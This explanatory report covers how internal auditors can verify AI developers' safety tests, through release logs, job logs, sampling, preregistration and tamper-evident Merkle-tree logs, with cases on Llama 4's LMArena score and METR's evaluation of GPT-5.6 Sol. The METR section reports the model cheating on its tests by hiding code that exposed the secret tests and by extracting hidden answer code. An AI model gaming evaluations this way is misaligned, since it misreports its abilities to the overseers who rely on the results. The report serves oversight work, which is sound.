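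System-level audits cover the controls around the model, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. Auditors can use established methods from IT and cybersecurity, and their findings stay valid longer. These audits can show whether the company would notice and contain a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the model's safeguards). But they don't measure how often jailbreaks succeed, so auditors can't tell the board whether the monitoring has to handle ten incidents a month or ten thousand.

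Governance-level audits examine who makes decisions, what information they use, and whether anyone can stop them. These audits are the cheapest because they rely mainly on interviews and documents, and because decision rights change slowly. Their weakness is that the paperwork can be sound while the controls fail, as happened at Equifax. An auditor could find both signatures on every release of the invented developer's models without learning that the score the officers signed was the best of five runs.

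A company that can afford only one level of audit will be tempted to choose governance because it is cheap and causes the least friction. That would be a reasonable place to start, but the board should know that it will get an opinion about decision-making and very little information about the tests.

### Who does the audits, and how often

A company can staff the function with its own employees, outsource it, or combine the two, which auditors call co-sourcing. Employees know the company and can follow a problem over several years. They also work inside its security perimeter, so sensitive files do not have to leave. But outsiders may not see their work as independent.

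Outsourcing internal audit is quick to set up and looks more independent than using an in-house team. The provider has experience planning and reporting audits, but it may know little about training AI models, and the company must share its most sensitive information with people outside its staff. The provider may also sell consulting to the company, and if it works under the company's control, it is still a first party.

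Gomez and colleagues favour employing the head of audit in-house and bringing in outside specialists for particular jobs. A company can change the arrangement as it grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit entirely in 2018, later moved to co-sourcing, and by 2024 did most of the work itself.

Co-sourcing adds work because someone has to track who checked what. Schuett gives the example of a board that believes its safety framework is effective without knowing that the company never implemented parts of it. This could easily happen when security auditors, model testers and compliance staff report separately and each assumes that another has covered the gap. Few companies in any industry have solved this problem. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals in which only 9% reported a mature system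 for combining such work.

Internal auditors usually review high-risk areas every year and low-risk areas every two or three years. This is slow for AI, because the computing power used to train notable models has doubled about every six months, or roughly quadrupled between annual audits. Threats can change even faster. In August 2025, Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which humans closely directed its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work.

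A formal audit can take several weeks and takes up the time of the safety staff it examines, so a company should not audit everything quarterly. Gomez and colleagues propose annual audits for governance and stable systems, and shorter cycles only for the areas of highest risk, for example after a serious incident or when a model crosses a capability threshold. They also suggest ad hoc reviews for unexpected events, such as a release that went ahead without the required sign-offs. These reviews take six to eight weeks and provide only limited assurance.

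Continuous auditing uses software to check controls all the time. A program could compare every release with the list of completed refusal tests and raise an alert within minutes if one was missing. For the developer that tested 39 of its 40 release candidates, this would be far better than an annual sample, which might easily miss the untested one. But the program needs engineers to maintain it and someone to audit it, and it detects only the problems it was written to detect. Revising the audit plan takes much less work than carrying out more audits, so an AI company has little reason to revise it only once a year. IIA guidance recommends reviewing the underlying risk assessment at least quarterly.

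### What the auditors can see

An auditor's access limits the assurance that the auditor can give. Gomez and colleagues sort the information into four kinds:

- Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describes how the company means to govern itself. Sharing it with auditors carries little security risk.
- Procedural information covers internal procedures, system documentation and test methods. Auditors need it to judge whether a control is well designed, but an attacker could use it to get around the control.
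- Operational information comes from interviews, walkthroughs and incident records, and it exposes the difference between the procedure and what people do. Boeing had documented procedures for building the 737 MAX, and audits found that staff systematically failed to follow them.
- Technical information includes model weights, raw test results and system logs. It gives the most direct evidence and would do the most damage if it leaked.

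An internal audit team mostly needs logs or frank conversations with engineers to check whether a developer ran its declared tests. If the team sees only policies and minutes, it can report that the company has a refusal test and that a committee discussed the score, but it won't find out that four runs of the test had failed.

Theft of the weights is one of the main risks, so giving everyone on the audit team unrestricted access would be reckless. Gomez and colleagues propose two tiers of access. General auditors read policies and governance documents on ordinary company systems. Technical evaluators examine weights, adversarial test logs and the results of dangerous-capability tests in a clean room, a locked-down environment with no outside network and no way to export data. The company can also limit each evaluator's access time and number of queries, and record everything they do there.

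This arrangement fits the profession's standards if the audit team as a whole can access everything it needs and only individual members face restrictions. If management can refuse the team a category of evidence, management controls what the auditors can find. In that case, Gomez and colleagues would have the auditors give only limited assurance and explain what they could not examine. The board should treat the refusal itself as an audit finding.

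### Which developers have internal auditors?

Very little public information links internal audit at any leading AI developer to its safety tests. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared eight developers' published frameworks with the EU Code's requirements. Anthropic's framework required audits of the security programme for its more dangerous models, with the findings going to management. OpenAI's required regular third-party security audits for highly capable models. Google DeepMind's framework mentioned auditing only as an example of a possible safeguard. The frameworks of Meta and xAI did not mention audit functions, and the institute found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

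The two strongest frameworks provided for audits of security, which protects the model from theft, but neither one's entry in the comparison describes an internal auditor who checks the dangerous-capability tests and reports to the board.

Undated job advertisements provide more recent hints. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader* describes building an internal audit team "from the ground up". The job covers model governance, responsible AI and human oversight, so safety work could fall within it. *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader* covers more conventional areas, including treasury, tax and payroll. OpenAI lists both jobs under Finance, and neither advertisement mentions its Preparedness Framework or tests for dangerous capabilities. In both, OpenAI expects the team to report to the board, executives and regulators, but does not specify who hires or dismisses the team's head.

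Anthropic has a Head of Internal Audit and has advertised for a *Head of IT SOX*, who would report to them. SOX is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on the accounts of listed companies, and the job is to prepare Anthropic's financial systems for a stock market listing. The advertisement doesn't mention the company's safety framework. The same person would design, implement and test controls, which is the overlap that the IIA warns about. External auditors would check the controls later, but the person who designed them could not give the board independent assurance about them.

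An older job advertisement, Anthropic's *Generalist, Responsible Scaling Team*, suggests that the company placed the checking of its safety framework outside internal audit. It listed "independent oversight and assurance" of Anthropic's commitments among the work of the team responsible for the framework. The Three Lines Model classes this as second-line work.

In 2025, Anthropic also published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, along with an internal review by its Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to look for ways the company's safety strategies could fail. Publishing an internal critique is unusual, and it is useful because readers can see where colleagues disagreed. But the reviewers were assessing an argument about the model, which is different from auditing whether the company followed its procedures. Anthropic also commissioned an outside review from METR,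 which a later section covers.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can elect some of the company's directors, the power to request external reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. It also made regular briefings of the trust mandatory. Unlike the briefings, which come from the company, the power to request reviews serves part of the purpose of internal audit, because the trustees no longer have to rely only on management's account.

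Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta are listed companies and have internal auditors, but their AI frameworks, as the Future of Life Institute describes them, give those auditors no role in safety testing. xAI's framework also contains nothing about internal audit. Schuett was probably right in 2023 that AI developers lacked an internal audit function, but this is no longer true of at least OpenAI and Anthropic. There is no public information on whether their auditors have ever examined the records of a dangerous-capability test. The signatories of the White House accord could settle part of this by announcing who their promised internal teams will report to.

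### Can employees audit their employer?

Internal auditors depend on the company for their salary and promotions, which may discourage them from reporting problems. An auditor who reports that a refusal test was invalid may delay a release worth billions of dollars, and will then have to keep working with the people who wanted it. Both of OpenAI's job advertisements for auditors also offer equity on top of the salary, so a finding that hurts the company's value costs the auditor money too. Illinois's ban on such financial interests covers only external auditors.

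The usual way to protect internal audit's independence is to have it report to the board. If directors decide who runs audit and what that person is paid, an executive can't openly punish the head of audit for a critical report. This protects the head better than the rest of the team, whose members may hope to move into a product or research job later. It also assumes a board that is willing and able to stand up to the chief executive. OpenAI's experience in 2023 casts some doubt on that assumption, since the directors who acted against management were the ones who had to leave.

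Cooling-off periods prevent auditors from judging their own past work, but they don't address the bias that can come from hoping for a future job. An engineer who helped build the refusal test should not audit it the following month, and banking supervisors recommend a gap for this reason. AI companies will find the rule inconvenient because the few people who understand a test well enough to audit it have often worked on it. They could assign such an engineer to audit a different team's tests in the meantime.

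An outside specialist brought in through co-sourcing to help audit a dangerous-capability test has less to fear from the head of research, because their career lies elsewhere. It's also harder for management to suppress a finding that a second organisation has seen. But the specialist still wants to be hired again, so it helps if the board's audit committee chooses the firm and receives its findings directly. Otherwise, the executives whose tests are under review can hire a more lenient firm the next year.

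## How can an auditor tell that a declared test was really run?

An auditor is checking the invented developer's claim that it followed its refusal-test rule for every release in a year. Asking the safety team for its test records, as most people would do first, isn't enough. The team could hand over perfect records for the models it tested and nothing for the ones it didn't, and the auditor would see no gap.

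### Listing the releases

The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard on audit sampling, warns that auditors can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. An auditor looking for unrecorded sales can start from the shipping documents, because goods leave the warehouse whether or not anyone records the sale.

An auditor can find untested releases by comparing the safety team's test records with the deployment system's logs, which show the model version that handles each customer's requests. Customer invoices and public release notes can serve as a cross-check. The safety team does not control the logs, invoices or release notes. If the logs list 40 versions and the safety team has 39 test records, the auditor can quickly identify the version without one. The logs leave out candidates that the developer considered but never released, so the auditor also needs the training team's register of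 model versions.

Before matching anything, the auditor should write down what counts as a release and what counts as a failure. HUD OIG's *Attribute Sampling* (2011), guidance from the inspector general of the US housing department, calls for a clear definition of an exception and a check that the list of items is complete. In this audit, if the auditor accepts that a preview isn't a release, the "preview" that went out at 94.1% drops off the list before the audit begins. A safer definition of a release covers any version that people outside the company could use.

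Each release then needs a matching test record with the hashes of the model and the prompt file, the settings, the scoring rule, the start and finish times, and the score. When an auditor can't examine a selected item, the PCAOB ordinarily requires them to count it as a deviation (a case where the control did not operate) and consider why they couldn't examine it. Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, has a similar rule. A developer that ran all forty tests but automatically deleted the logs after 30 days would fail on most of its releases, and it should, because nobody could distinguish it from a developer that ran only three.

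### Looking for unreported runs

An auditor who starts from the company's releases can find models that were released without a test. To find tests that were run but never reported, such as the four failed runs behind a published 96%, the auditor has to start from the records of what ran on the company's computers and trace each run to the safety team's files.

Every run uses processors, and the software that allocates them usually logs who started each job, when, and with which model. The auditor lists the jobs that ran the refusal prompts on a release candidate, then ticks off those the safety team reported. If there are five jobs and one report, the team has four runs to explain. Some explanations will be innocent, such as a server crash after twelve prompts. The auditor should still look at the partial results, since a team could stop a run when the early answers look bad and call it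 a crash.

Billing records are too coarse to reveal a test this small. If an answer averages 500 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and a million tokens cost $10, a run of 1,000 answers costs about $5, too little to notice in an AI company's computing bill. Tests in which a model works for hours on each task are much easier to find this way. The refusal test may be easier to trace through its scoring. If the developer pays another company for the model that decides which answers count as refusals, each run sends that supplier about 1,000 requests. If an invoice shows 5,000 requests in a month with one reported run, the developer needs to explain the other 4,000.

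This search covers only computers the auditor knows about. A researcher who copies the model to an unlisted machine can test it there without appearing in the job logs, so the auditor also has to find out who can copy the weights and where the copies went.

### Was it the right model, before the decision?

The auditor next computes the hash of the model file on the servers that customers use and compares it with the hash in the test record. The auditor should compute this hash from the file itself, because someone could have typed the same number into a spreadsheet twice without checking the file. The auditor checks the settings around the model in the same way.

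A mismatch can occur without any cheating. Developers often convert a model to a more compact numerical format before serving it, which changes the hash even if the model behaves almost identically. The developer can avoid the problem by testing the converted file. If it tested the original, the auditor needs the record of the conversion and a fresh run on the version that customers get. These checks assume that the auditor can open the files. A later section covers ways to prove a match to someone who can't.

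The date on a test report is easy to falsify when the person who enters it also benefits from it. The auditor should therefore compare it with times recorded in other systems, such as the job log, the calendar entry for the release meeting and the deployment record.

The test also has to come before the decision to release the model, which may be made well before the release itself. Suppose the run finished on Tuesday and the model went live on Thursday, but the sales team had promised it to customers the previous Friday. The developer technically followed its rule to test before release, but it had committed to the release before it had the result.

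### Reading, rescoring and rerunning

The auditor should read some of the raw transcripts (the prompts and the model's full answers), because a plausible score can conceal errors. For example, the server might time out on 100 of 1,000 prompts and return blank answers. An automatic scorer would count the blanks as refusals, but a person reading the file would notice them within minutes. If the model refused 850 of the other 900 prompts and answered 50, the reported refusal rate would be 95%, a pass, but the rate on prompts it actually received would be 94.4%.

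Next, the auditor rescores a sample of answers using the developer's own written rule. Using a different rule would test whether the measure is good, which is a separate question. The sample should come mainly from answers that the developer scored as refusals, because any harmful answer miscounted as a refusal would be there and not among the 40 recorded failures in a run that scored 96%.

Rerunning the whole test is the most direct check on the score, but the auditor should not expect identical results. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often refusal decisions flip when only the random numbers change, using models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, small by current standards. The mean flip rate was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. A single run agreed with the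 verdict from repeated sampling 92.5% of the time, and the paper recommends at least three samples per prompt.

The total score varies much less between runs than the individual answers do, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. If a model refuses each prompt with a 96% chance, independently, two honest runs of 1,000 prompts will differ by no more than 17 refusals about 95% of the time. A reported 960 is therefore compatible with a rerun of 946, even though the rerun fails. The developer has to explain a rerun of 920, because the difference is too large.

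A rerun that matches the published score also can't prove that the original test was run. If the rerun gives 958, the published score was about right, but a developer could have guessed 96% from the previous model's score and skipped the test. Only records made at the time can show that someone ran it in March.

### Evidence from the rest of the company

Gomez and colleagues list the evidence internal auditors would need for reasonable assurance at each phase of a model's life, with an example test for each item. The table shows a selection, with each test applied to the invented developer in the last column.

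| Phase | Evidence | Example test | Applied to the refusal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Safety framework | Find documented cases where it stopped or materially changed a decision | Has a score below 95% ever held back a candidate? |
| Governance | Minutes of the board and risk committee | Look for releases that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns | Did anyone object to the 94.1% preview? |
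| Data | Logs of filtered training data | Confirm that the filters removed known kinds of harmful content | Did the filters also keep the test prompts out? |
| Development | Change logs for code and settings | Look for unauthorised or undocumented changes | Did anyone edit the scoring script between releases? |
| Before release | Unredacted reports of attempts to break the model's safeguards | Check that fixes address root causes, not just particular prompts | Did the team train the model on the 1,000 prompts? |
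| Before release | Dangerous-capability tests | Confirm that evaluators tried hard enough to draw out the capability | Did the evaluators rephrase requests that the model refused? |
| After release | Incident reports | Verify that incidents led to changes in models, controls or policy | Did harmful answers in real use lead to new prompts? |

The test of the safety framework is the most useful of these for checking whether results are reported truthfully. If a rule has never held back a candidate, the developer may build very safe models, or someone may always find a way to pass. The auditor can plot the scores of all forty candidates to investigate. If twelve lie just above 95% and none just below, something is probably wrong. If borderline scores were equally likely to fall on either side, this would happen about once in 4,000 times. Perhaps somebody reran the borderline cases or rescored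 them until they passed.

Neither of the list's pre-release tests checks for unreported runs, so an auditor using the list should also search the job logs for them.

### How many records are enough?

Auditors rarely have time to examine the records of all 40,000 scored answers from the forty tests, but they can check a random sample. If 5% of the records are faulty, the probability that *n* random records contain no fault is 0.95^n, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches 59. So if an auditor checks 59 random records and finds no fault, they can exclude a fault rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence.

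| Fault rate to exclude | Clean records needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Published guidance gives similar numbers. The PCAOB uses the example of 60 items with no deviations against a tolerable rate of 5%, and HUD OIG sets a minimum of 65 items for large populations at the same levels. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut for surgeons. If none of *n* patients has had a particular complication, and *n* is more than 30, the upper limit on its risk is about 3/*n*.

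These numbers hold only if the auditor, not the safety team, chooses the records at random and every record has a chance of selection. The list of records must also be complete, because the sample provides no evidence about records missing from the list. Finally, the auditor must recognise faults in the sampled records. The PCAOB treats failure to do so as a separate risk, which a larger sample won't remove. For example, a tired reviewer who misses half the scoring errors in a sample of 59 records will still miss half in a sample of 299.

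A low overall fault rate can also hide a serious problem in one release. Suppose 300 of the 40,000 answers have false scores, all from the same model. The overall fault rate is only 0.75%, but nearly a third of that model's result is based on false scores. A random sample of 299 answers would miss all the false scores about one time in ten. The auditor should therefore draw a separate sample from each release that matters.

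For a single release, the auditor can work out how many scoring errors would change the outcome. If the developer reported 960 refusals, at least 11 of them must be wrong for the true number to fall below 950 (ignoring any mistakes in the other direction). If exactly 11 are wrong, a random sample of about 230 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Finding one error would justify rescoring all 960, which might take one person a few days, though it wouldn't prove that there are ten more.

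Sampling is a poor way to check whether all forty releases had a test. HUD OIG suggests examining five items from a population of 20 to 49, but if one of the 40 releases was untested, a sample of five would find it only one time in eight. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the auditor would have to check 38 releases, and checking all 40 takes little more work. Under the PCAOB's rules for checking account balances, auditors individually examine any item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, and the same reasoning surely applies to a release that could help someone build a weapon.

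If one of the 59 records has a fault, the auditor can no longer draw the same conclusion and can exclude only fault rates above about 8%. Drawing another 59 records and reporting only the second sample if it is clean would be the kind of selective reporting that the audit is meant to catch. HUD OIG requires auditors to report every exception. The cause of a fault also matters. A mistyped date is an error, but the PCAOB wants auditors to consider the wider implications of an irregularity, and a deliberately backdated test report would cast doubt on everything else the same person signed.

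### The best of ten runs

Selective reporting is harder to catch than fabrication because every published statement can be true. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three studies and publishes only the one with a positive result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns about developers who publish results only for models with safeguards switched on. Those results understate how dangerous a model would be if someone bypassed its safeguards after release.

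Repeating a test and keeping the best result raises the chance of a pass. The borderline model from the first section, with its 94% chance of refusing each prompt, refuses 940 of 1,000 prompts on average. The standard deviation, or typical spread between runs, is √(1000 × 0.94 × 0.06), or about 7.5. The pass mark of 950 is about 1.3 standard deviations above the average, so the model has about a one-in-ten chance of passing a single run. The probability that ten independent runs all fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A team that runs the test ten times and keeps the best result therefore has about a 65% chance of passing a model that should fail.

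The figure of 65% assumes that every prompt is equally uncertain, which is unrealistic. A model might always refuse 900 of the prompts and have a 40% chance of refusing each of the other 100. Its average is still 940, but the scores vary less, so a single run has less than a 3% chance of passing, and ten runs have about a 24% chance of producing at least one pass. If the answers are fixed, rerunning the test doesn't help, and a team that wants to pass has to change the model, the settings or the scorer. An auditor should look for those changes as well as for repeated runs.

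Registering runs in advance removes most of the advantage of repeating a test and reporting only the best result. Before a run, the team enters the hashes of the model and the prompts, the scoring rule, the threshold and the planned number of runs in a log whose entries it can't change. It also states how it will combine the results of several runs into one decision. Afterwards it records the result of every run, including those that crashed. The auditor then compares the number of runs in the log with the number of jobs on the computers and the number of results in the published report.

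If the registered rule is that only the first run counts, the 94% model has a 10% chance of passing, however often the team repeats the test. This is still uncomfortably high, because a small test is imprecise even when it is reported honestly. A better rule would be to register ten runs and use their average. Under the same assumption of equally uncertain prompts, the 94% model would then pass less than once in 10,000 attempts.

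Registration doesn't prevent a team from testing the model unofficially, fixing whatever failed, and registering a run only when it expects to pass. This is ordinary engineering if the team retrained the model to behave better in general, but if it trained the model on the test prompts, the score no longer measures the model's general behavior. The register would look the same in both cases, and an auditor could tell them apart only from the job logs and the training data.

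Preregistering AI evaluations has support but is very little used. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a protocol for registering evaluations and reporting them afterwards, and two of its ten authors work at the European Commission's AI Office. According to Manifund's *PRML*, a project page for a tool that makes such registrations tamper-evident, NIST's draft guidance of January 2026 compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific preregistration. The same page reports that *Evaluation Cards* (2026) found preregistration details for 0.0% of the 635 benchmarks it checked. Both claims come from a page that promotes a tool, and the figure covers benchmarks, not developers' private tests. Still, it would be surprising if companies were preregistering their private tests when the practice is so rare for public benchmarks.

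A developer can register the hash of its prompt file without revealing the prompts, and later show the file to an auditor, who checks that the hash matches. Secrecy is therefore not a good reason to leave a test unregistered.

### Llama 4 on LMArena

In April 2025, it became public that the model Meta had tested on LMArena differed from the one it released. LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, and AI companies like to advertise high scores.

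Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the announcement of its new models, promoted one called Maverick and gave an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". The version that Meta released for download was a different one. The experimental version ranked second. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the public version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, although neighbouring models' scores often differed only slightly.

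LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the model tended to give long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. LMArena also promised to update the leaderboard's policies, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces.

A Meta spokesperson said the model was a chat-optimised version that the company had experimented with, and that it also performed well on LMArena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate allegation that the company had trained its models on test sets. He blamed the uneven quality that users noticed on other companies' services, which he said needed several days to get the new models working properly. In these replies, neither of them explained why Meta announced one model with another model's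 score.

When Yann LeCun left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the Financial Times that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). LeCun has also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so his account is probably not first-hand.

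Meta disclosed that the tested model differed from the public one, but in two words that most readers would overlook. An auditor could have found the difference by comparing hashes, without having to interpret the wording. Anyone who downloaded the public model could get its hash, so if LMArena had required Meta to submit the tested model's hash, the mismatch would have been obvious on the first day.

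*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had also tested 27 private models on LMArena's main leaderboard in the weeks before the Llama 4 release. LMArena let some companies test models privately and publish only the score they preferred. To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

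The gap between the identical copies is worrying because it is within the margin of error. A company that submits enough versions and keeps the best will on average publish a score that is too high, even if the versions are equally good. Eight of the thirteen researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta, and they acknowledge that they submitted Cohere's models to the leaderboard. But anyone could easily repeat their experiment with identical copies. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently and limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time per company. These rules would serve the same purpose as a register of runs inside a company.

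### GPT-5.6 Sol and the missing number

An evaluator can run a test properly and still not get a usable result. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the hours a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed information about the secret tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

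The result depends almost entirely on how the evaluator scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

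There is a reasonable case for each treatment. Counting cheating as failure seems fair because the model has not shown that it can do the task, but it might have succeeded honestly if it had tried, and then 11.3 hours is too low. Leaving the attempts out avoids having to score them, but it removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, though finding and exploiting the bugs takes some skill too. METR adds that the wording of the test's instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

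This evaluation could pass every check described so far. An auditor could confirm that METR tested the right model, kept the transcripts and followed its usual method. Advance registration would have settled which number to report, since METR's standard rule gives 11.3 hours. But METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, so publishing only the 11.3 hours would have misled readers even though it followed METR's rule.

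METR still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says that the review did not change its conclusions. An auditor with this file could confirm that the evaluation took place and that METR reported it honestly. If OpenAI had set its threshold at 40 hours, for example, the auditor could not confirm that the model was below it.

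## What do signed and append-only logs prove?

A register of test runs helps an auditor only if the safety team can't secretly rewrite it after seeing the results. In an ordinary database, an administrator can change a refusal rate from 94.1% to 96% and leave no trace. In an append-only log, altering or removing an old entry also changes a short summary number, so an outsider who kept the earlier number can detect the change. Cryptography can't stop a company from wiping its own disks, so "append-only" means only that outsiders can check whether old entries have been changed or removed.

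### From one signed record to a chain

Suppose the invented developer's test machine finishes a run in March with 941 refusals out of 1,000. It writes a record containing that result, the time, the scoring rule, and the hashes of the model and the prompt file. The machine then signs the record, which exposes later changes by anyone without the key. But someone with the key can write a new record showing 960 refusals, sign it and delete the old one, and the new signature will be valid. Deleting the record without replacing it also leaves every other signature valid.

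Chaining the records makes both changes harder to hide. Each new record includes the hash of the one before, so April's record contains March's hash and May's contains April's. If someone edits the March record, its hash no longer matches the one stored in April's. They can put the new hash into April's record, but that changes April's hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in May's. To hide one edit, they have to rewrite and re-sign every later record.

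*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes such a chain for a service that certifies the dates of documents. The chain is meant to work even if the service is dishonest. A client sends the hash of a document, and the service returns a signed certificate with a sequence number, the time, the client's identity, the hash and details of the previous certificate. The service can't back-date a document, because it has already issued the certificates that would have to contain the document's hash. It can't post-date one either, because the certificate would have to contain hashes that other clients haven't sent yet.

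Haber and Stornetta acknowledge that the service could still cheat in one way, by preparing a fake chain longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check. A company that keeps its own log can do this easily. The invented developer has forty test records, and a script could rewrite and re-sign all of them in seconds. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposed system for controlling what AI agents may do, also chains its records and recommends storing the latest hash outside the system. Without that outside copy, a privileged user could rewrite the entire table without being detected.

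A log is easier to defend against an intruder than against its owner. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* proposes a scheme in which the logging machine shares a starting key with a trusted machine elsewhere. After each entry, the logging machine hashes the current key to get the next one and permanently deletes the old key. Nobody can reverse the hash, so an intruder who takes over on Thursday can't forge Wednesday's entries. The intruder can delete them, but the trusted machine will detect this the next time the two machines communicate. From Thursday on, the intruder can write anything. The scheme is a poor fit for a developer under suspicion, because whoever sets up the logging machine can keep a copy of the first key and derive all the others from it.

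### A Merkle tree worked by hand

Checking a hash chain means going through all of it. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach estimate that a hash chain might need 800 megabytes of data to prove that one event is in a log of 80 million, while their prototype needed 3 kilobytes.

The saving comes from a Merkle tree. The log hashes its entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) compares this to a tournament in which the organisers publicise only the winner.

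Real hashes are too long to work with by hand, so this example uses two-digit numbers and a toy rule for combining them: multiply the left number by 3 and the right number by 7, add the results, and keep the last two digits. The eight entries are test records, and entry 3 is the March run with 941 refusals.

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 | Entry 5 | Entry 6 | Entry 7 | Entry 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
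| Hash of each entry | 15 | 55 | 37 | 81 | 26 | 63 | 90 | 49 |
| Hash of each pair | 30 | | 78 | | 19 | | 13 | |
| Hash of each group of four | 36 | | | | 48 | | | |
| Root | 44 | | | | | | | |

An auditor who knows that the root is 44 wants to check that the March record is in the log. The auditor hashes the record and gets 37. The developer then supplies an inclusion proof, which consists of three hashes (81, 30 and 48) and the side on which each one belongs. The auditor combines them in order:

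1. 3 × 37 + 7 × 81 = 678, which gives 78.
2. 3 × 30 + 7 × 78 = 636, which gives 36.
3. 3 × 36 + 7 × 48 = 444, which gives 44.

The result matches the root, so the record is in the log. The auditor has checked this without reading the other seven entries, which is useful when those entries describe how to get dangerous help from a model.

Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. A log with sixteen entries needs four hashes, and one with a million needs about twenty, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. At the common size of 32 bytes each, twenty hashes take up 640 bytes.

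The toy rule is insecure because anyone could find other numbers that lead to 44. Nobody knows a feasible way to do this with the hash functions that real logs use. But a proof still reveals the hashes of some neighbouring entries. If an entry contained only a score, an auditor could hash all 1,001 possible scores and see which one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it.

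### Catching an edited result

Suppose that someone later changes the March result from 941 to 960 and recomputes the tree. The new record's hash is 61.

| | Original log | Edited log |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of entry 3 | 37 | 61 |
| Hash of entries 3 and 4 | 78 | 50 |
| Hash of entries 1 to 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Root | 44 | 56 |

The edited log is internally consistent. The developer can give a valid inclusion proof for the false record, using the same three hashes as before and ending at 56. An auditor who sees only this log will find nothing wrong, but one who wrote down the old root, 44, before the edit can see that somebody has changed the tree. The old root doesn't reveal the original score. To learn the score, the auditor needs a copy of the original record, which will still pass the check against 44.

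An honest log's root also changes whenever someone adds an entry, so the auditor needs a way to distinguish growth from tampering. The developer can provide a consistency proof, which shows that the new tree contains all the old entries, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the auditor wrote down the root, 41, when the log had six entries. For the eight-entry tree, the developer supplies 36, 19 and 13. The auditor combines 36 and 19 to get the old root, 41. To get the new root, the auditor combines 19 and 13 to get 48, then 36 and 48 to get 44. In the edited log, the first four entries hash to 40 instead of 36, and combining 40 with 19 gives 53, not 41. With a real hash function, the developer couldn't construct a proof that led to both the old root and the edited log's root.

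The best-known use of these proofs is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to check that a website is genuine. Under its standard, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, the log's operator periodically signs a tree head containing the time, the number of entries and the root. For a log with a million entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes. If the invented developer signs two tree heads that it can't reconcile, the auditor can show both to a regulator, and because they are signed, the developer can't plausibly claim that the auditor recorded them wrongly.

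### Proving when a record existed

The time in a tree head comes from the operator's own clock. The developer can get a more reliable date by sending a record's hash, but not the record itself, to an independent timestamping service, which adds the time, signs both and returns them. The internet standard RFC 3161 specifies the format, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes in its proposal for preserving evidence about AI agents. An officer who signs two days after a release can still type in an earlier date, but an honest service won't stamp the record with that date.

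Newspapers can serve the same purpose by printing the current hash. The company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), which shows photographs of Haber in 2018 with the hash circled in the New York Times. To back-date a document, a forger would have to alter copies of the newspaper in libraries and homes.

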